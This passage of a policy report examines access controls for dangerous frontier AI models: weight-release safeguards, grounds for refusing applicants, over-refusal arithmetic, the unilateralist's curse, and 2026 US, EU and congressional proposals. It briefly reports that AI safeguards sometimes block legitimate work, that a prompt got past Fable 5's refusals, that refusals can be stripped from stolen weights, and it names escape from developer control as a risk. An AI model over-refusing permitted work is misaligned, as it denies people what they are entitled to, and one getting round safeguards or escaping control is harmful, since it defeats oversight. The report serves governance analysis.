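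A developer could also release only part of a model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers. This would preserve some control, but it would slow the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encrypting the weights so they can't be used without the developer's help is so far practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

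### Hosted models fail too

Refusals and filters on a hosted model leave its dangerous knowledge in place, so the right prompt can get past them, as one did with Fable 5 in June 2026. But the host can then fix the weakness for every user at once, as Anthropic did.

Hosting also fails completely as a safeguard if someone steals the weights. The thief gets the model without filters, monitoring or bans, and can remove its refusals, as anyone with the weights can. This is one reason Anthropic covers the security of its weights in a report on catastrophic risk.

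Data filtering would give some protection if a model were stolen, but it would also remove abilities that vetted users want. Modular training wouldn't necessarily protect against theft, since a thief who took the complete model would get every module.

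## How to decide who is excluded, and who decides

No known safeguard reliably survives the release of a model's weights, so a developer that considers its work dangerous has to choose who gets it. It needs grounds for refusing people, and someone has to judge whether those grounds are good.

### Seven grounds for refusal

A recipient may intend harm or cause it by accident. A thief or a government may also take the material from an honest recipient. Most grounds for exclusion address only one of these dangers.

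| Ground | How well it predicts harm | How easily an applicant can fake it | Whom it wrongs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated purpose | Poorly, unless someone checks later use against it | Very easily | People who describe their work badly or must keep it confidential |
| Record of misuse | Well for repeat offenders, not at all for first offenders | Easily, by opening a new account | People whom a filter flagged by mistake, or whose account a thief used |
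| Competence | Well for accidents, poorly for malice | With some effort, through false credentials | Beginners and the self-taught |
| Security of the recipient's systems | Well for theft, poorly for malice | Easily on a form, with difficulty in an inspection | Small and poor organisations |
| Employer | Fairly well, if the employer supervises its staff | Easily with a shell company, less so with a well-known name | Independent researchers |
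| Ownership | Fairly well for pressure from a hostile state, poorly for crime | By hiding the real owner | Subsidiaries with no link to the state |
| Nationality | Poorly | By working through a citizen | Nearly all the foreigners it covers |

A record of misuse is the fairest of these grounds, because it depends on what the applicant has done. Providers can also check it automatically. OpenAI reviews flagged accounts across many conversations, since a single request for an exploit could come from a criminal or a tester. But OpenAI admits in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that its safeguards may sometimes block legitimate work. If a provider counted every blocked request as misuse, its most active security testers would have some of the worst records. A person should therefore review the flags before they count against anyone.

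Requiring proof of competence makes more sense as protection against accidents than against malice, because a certificate in breaking into networks also shows that the applicant could be a capable criminal. Professionals do have careers to lose, though, which may deter them from misuse.

Suppose a security researcher has fled Iran and works alone in Berlin. She has never misused anything, but she could fail on employer and nationality, and perhaps on competence if she taught herself. A dishonest engineer at a large American bank would pass on all seven grounds until someone caught him. A provider would do better to choose grounds that fit the danger. It could rely on purpose and record for most uses, ask about security and supervision for the most dangerous ones, and consider ownership when it is worried about a hostile government. Nationality adds very little once the provider has asked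 about the rest.

### A million applicants

Even an accurate check refuses many honest people when few applicants are dangerous. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply to use a model and 100 of them intend harm. A check that stops 90% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones would stop 90 dangerous people and refuse 49,995 honest ones, or more than 550 for each dangerous person stopped. To refuse no more honest people than dangerous ones, it could wrongly refuse only about one honest applicant in 11,000.

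An appeal process would help most of the honest people who are refused. If 80% of everyone refused access appealed, and reviewers approved 90% of the honest people and 10% of the dangerous ones, about 36,000 honest people and seven dangerous ones would gain access. The provider would have to handle some 40,000 appeals, which at half an hour each is a year's work for about ten people.

The provider could also check only those who want the most dangerous functions, such as writing exploits, and give everyone else an ordinary version. Suppose 20,000 of the million applicants want those functions, including all 100 who intend harm. The same check would stop 90 of those 100 but refuse only 995 honest people, who could still use the ordinary version.

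| Arrangement | Dangerous people stopped | Honest people refused | Honest refusals per dangerous person stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check everyone | 90 | 49,995 | 556 |
| Check everyone, with appeals | 83 | 13,999 | 169 |
| Check only for dangerous functions | 90 | 995 | 11 |
| Check only for dangerous functions, with appeals | 83 | 279 | 3 |

Checking applicants only when they want access to dangerous functions helps honest applicants far more than appeals do, but it works only if the ordinary version can't perform those functions.

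All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many real applicants intend harm. If 10,000 of the million did, the first check would stop 9,000 of them and refuse 49,500 honest people, a tradeoff most people would probably accept. The ten dangerous people who get through in the original example matter more in some fields than in others. Stopping 90% of fraudsters would prevent a lot of fraud, but even ten people with real help in making a virus might be too many.

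A dangerous applicant can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, seven attempts would give him a better than even chance of getting in. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. This is fair to honest firms that forgot a document, but reviewers need to recognise someone who returns under another name.

### The unilateralist's curse

Checking applicants works only if one provider controls the material, because when several groups have made the same discovery, any of them can publish it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

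If 20 groups hold the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The group that publishes will probably be the one that most underestimated the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

The groups may not be as independent as this assumes. If they all read the same papers and make the same mistakes, the chance is closer to 5%.

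Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can consider what it would mean if no other group thought publication was safe, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. To bring the overall chance of a mistake down to 5%, each group would have to reduce its error rate from 5% to about 0.26%. The groups could also defer to a shared rule, such as a vote. If publication required just three of the 20 groups to consider it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 8%.

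These remedies are hard to use in AI. Competing companies often don't know what the others have found, and telling each other may spread the information everyone wants to contain. An agreement among the leading laboratories also wouldn't bind outsiders such as Gokaslan and Cohen, who released their copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

When weights are given to a limited group, the chance of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests that in high-stakes fields some weights might be shared only with verified users for approved purposes, as sensitive medical data is. If 100 organisations received the weights and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, there would be a 63% chance of at least one leak. The security of the recipient's systems therefore matters much more for weights than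 for a hosted account.

The curse also works in the other direction. Suppose the result is harmless and useful, but any of the 20 groups can veto its publication. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 64% chance that it won't be published. A single gatekeeper avoids both problems but may be too cautious, because everyone will blame it if it approves a paper that leads to a disaster, while hardly anyone will notice if blocking a paper delays a treatment by five years. A board that votes seems safer than either a veto or a single official. In 2012 the US biosecurity board approved Fouchier's bird flu paper by 12 votes to 6. If each member had held a veto, any of the six who voted against the paper could have blocked it.

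### Developers, conferences and auditors

Developers know the most about their own models and can act fastest. But they profit from selling some things and hiding others, and a developer who decides alone is subject to the unilateralist's curse.

Conference reviewers have less commercial interest in the outcome and are good at judging methods. But they usually see a paper too late to keep it private, because its authors have often already posted it online. The conference can then deny the authors recognition, but it can't undo the paper's release. It also has no control over a company that releases a model without submitting a paper.

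An independent body can do better where it has the relevant experts and controls the material, as IBBIS does with the toxin sequences. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is an outside auditor. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that relied largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

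An auditor hired by a company may hesitate to upset it, and under a voluntary accord the company can ignore the advice. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The lack of clearances matters if the strongest reason for refusing someone is secret intelligence about who they work for.

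### Who chose GPT-5.6's first users?

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the US government a part in these decisions, but on a voluntary basis. It told agencies to set up a framework under which developers could work with the government to determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), developers would then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners with the government. The law firm Freshfields reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

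Some officials had talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. Tech Policy Press notes that the order rules this out. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that access would start with 20 partners, and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had told employees the government was approving access customer by customer.

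OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in its public announcement, saying only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it sent names and the government gave feedback. This doesn't show whether the government rejected anyone, or what would have happened if OpenAI had ignored the feedback.

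The accounts also differ about how the restriction ended. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official denied that the administration had given permission, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release a model.

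Both accounts could be accurate. No law required OpenAI to ask for permission, but two weeks before the preview the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. A company that had seen this might well treat a request as an order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, makes this argument. Conner also warns that while the rules remain secret, a president could favour his own party before an election by naming its national committee a trusted partner and leaving out the other party's.

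Conner's example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that the government chose GPT-5.6's users for political reasons. But outsiders can't rule that out, because the government published no criteria. Even a list of the people it turned down, with a short reason for each, would have made the process much easier to judge.

### The test that open models skip

The administration finalised its testing framework on 3 August but didn't publish the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials described it to selected companies at a closed meeting the next day. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the public couldn't tell how the government would judge a model's safety, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

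According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, people familiar with the meeting said that open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would be exempt from the US tests. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cited American reports that the tests would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The government and the companies might disagree about what counts as state of the art. Exempt models could come under review later if their abilities improved enough.

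The government has practical reasons for this exemption. The United States can't easily make a company in Beijing submit a model to a voluntary American test, and the administration wants to encourage American open models. But the government chose to exempt the models that nobody can recall while testing those that a company can still repair or withdraw. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten days after the meeting. When CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, the weights had been publicly available for about three weeks.

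According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the government could enforce a rule on open models through the companies that host them. People usually download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would make a dangerous model harder to find and less attractive to ordinary businesses. It would be much less effective against a foreign government or a criminal gang with its own servers, and it would mostly stop people who obey the law.

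### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for open models, but it doesn't require anyone to get approval before releasing one. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for the companies that build on the model. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from this if the weights, design and instructions for use are public, but they still need a copyright policy and have to publish a summary of the training data. A licence with conditions, like the one for GLM-5.3, might not count as open.

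The exemption doesn't cover a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. This seems more sensible than the American exemption, because the duties depend on the danger. But the developer does the testing and decides whether to release the model. The Commission can later order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which would work well for a hosted model but hardly at all for weights that people have already downloaded.

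*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that US state laws such as California's and New York's, like international rules, focus on making developers write and publish safety plans. Publishing a plan lets outsiders see whether the developer follows it, but doesn't give anyone else the power to block a release.

### Sacks's "DMV for AI"

David Sacks thinks a licensing agency would be worse than the problem. In August 2026, he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports his three main objections: models would wait in long queues for approval, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones that faced no such limits, and control of a very powerful technology would become too centralised. Sean Cairncross,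 the National Cyber Director, worries that any set of regulations would be obsolete within 48 hours.

Kahn replies that plenty of industries do well under safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many regulations, and China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison doesn't quite answer Sacks, because restaurants don't need a new licence for each dish they add. A deadline for government reviews would be a better answer. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

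Two months is a long time when the best open models are only about four to seven months behind in hacking. But a review would delay sales but not research, since the company could keep working on its next model. Sacks's point about centralisation is stronger, and it applies at least as well to the informal system the administration built. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Fortune that this system already amounts to licensing, without consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power.

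### Anthropic's answer, and the bills in Congress

When the government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic said it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Earlier that month, the company had proposed a framework with required tests, at least one independent evaluator, and fines linked to a developer's worldwide revenue (Quartz, 2026).

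Anthropic has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, the government could block a model only if it foresaw that the model would soon cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model.

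Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) repeats the common complaint that required testing would favour Anthropic over smaller developers. The June framework largely addresses this, because it applies to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A rich company that publishes open weights would still have to comply.

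The draft would also protect Anthropic from the government. The Commerce Department might have struggled to persuade a judge that the model threatened a billion dollars in damage, based on the public evidence about the Fable jailbreak. The bill would also override some state laws, which would help every large developer. None of this makes the court requirement a bad idea, since a judge would protect Anthropic's competitors as well. The high threshold is harder to defend for biology, where the government may have good reason to worry long before it can show that an attack is near.

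Congress was considering several rival bills by early December 2026. None had become law.

| Rule or proposal | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US framework, August 2026 | The government, if the developer volunteers | Officially nobody |
| EU AI Act | The developer | The developer beforehand; the European Commission can order withdrawal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, with outside evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
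| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | The agency, unless it misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the last three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act is the closest to what Sacks fears. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. That counts in its favour, because a company can challenge a published rule more easily than an instruction given by phone.

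### A chance to object

None of these bills would much help an honest applicant who can't find out why she was refused. Critics of the GPT-5.6 process told Fortune that it had no published criteria and no way to appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also calls for federal legislation, and says it is needed whether or not the order against Fable was wise.

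Courts alone are too slow to handle appeals against exclusion. The government lifted the order against Fable a week after Legion LegalTech sued, before any judge had ruled on it. A useful appeal would have to take only days and go to someone other than the official or company that made the first decision.

The government could also prevent some disputes by publishing its standards in advance. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could work out which technical features of a model cause concern and list them in an existing category of the export rules. Every developer would then know roughly which models the rules covered.

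Giving reasons to individual applicants is harder, because a detailed explanation would teach an impostor what to fake next time. A provider can still say which ground it relied on, such as ownership or an earlier violation, and let the applicant correct a mistake. If the evidence is secret, an independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine it on the applicant's behalf. This may not fully satisfy the applicant, but it is much better than letting a provider refuse without explaining the decision to anyone.

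### Agreement between countries

National rules don't remove the unilateralist's curse, because a model that one government blocks may be legal to publish elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares rules for open-weight models in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, finds no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness based on rigorous risk assessment. Governments don't seem to be moving in that direction, since CSIS reports that international meetings have shifted from safety towards sovereignty and investment.

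No government backs a treaty as broad as the one Scher and colleagues drafted. A narrower agreement looks more plausible, such as one on the biological tests that Amodei thinks China might accept. Each country could check the other's open models, because the weights would be public. A country that found a violation would be too late to have that model recalled, but it could perhaps demand better tests before the next release.
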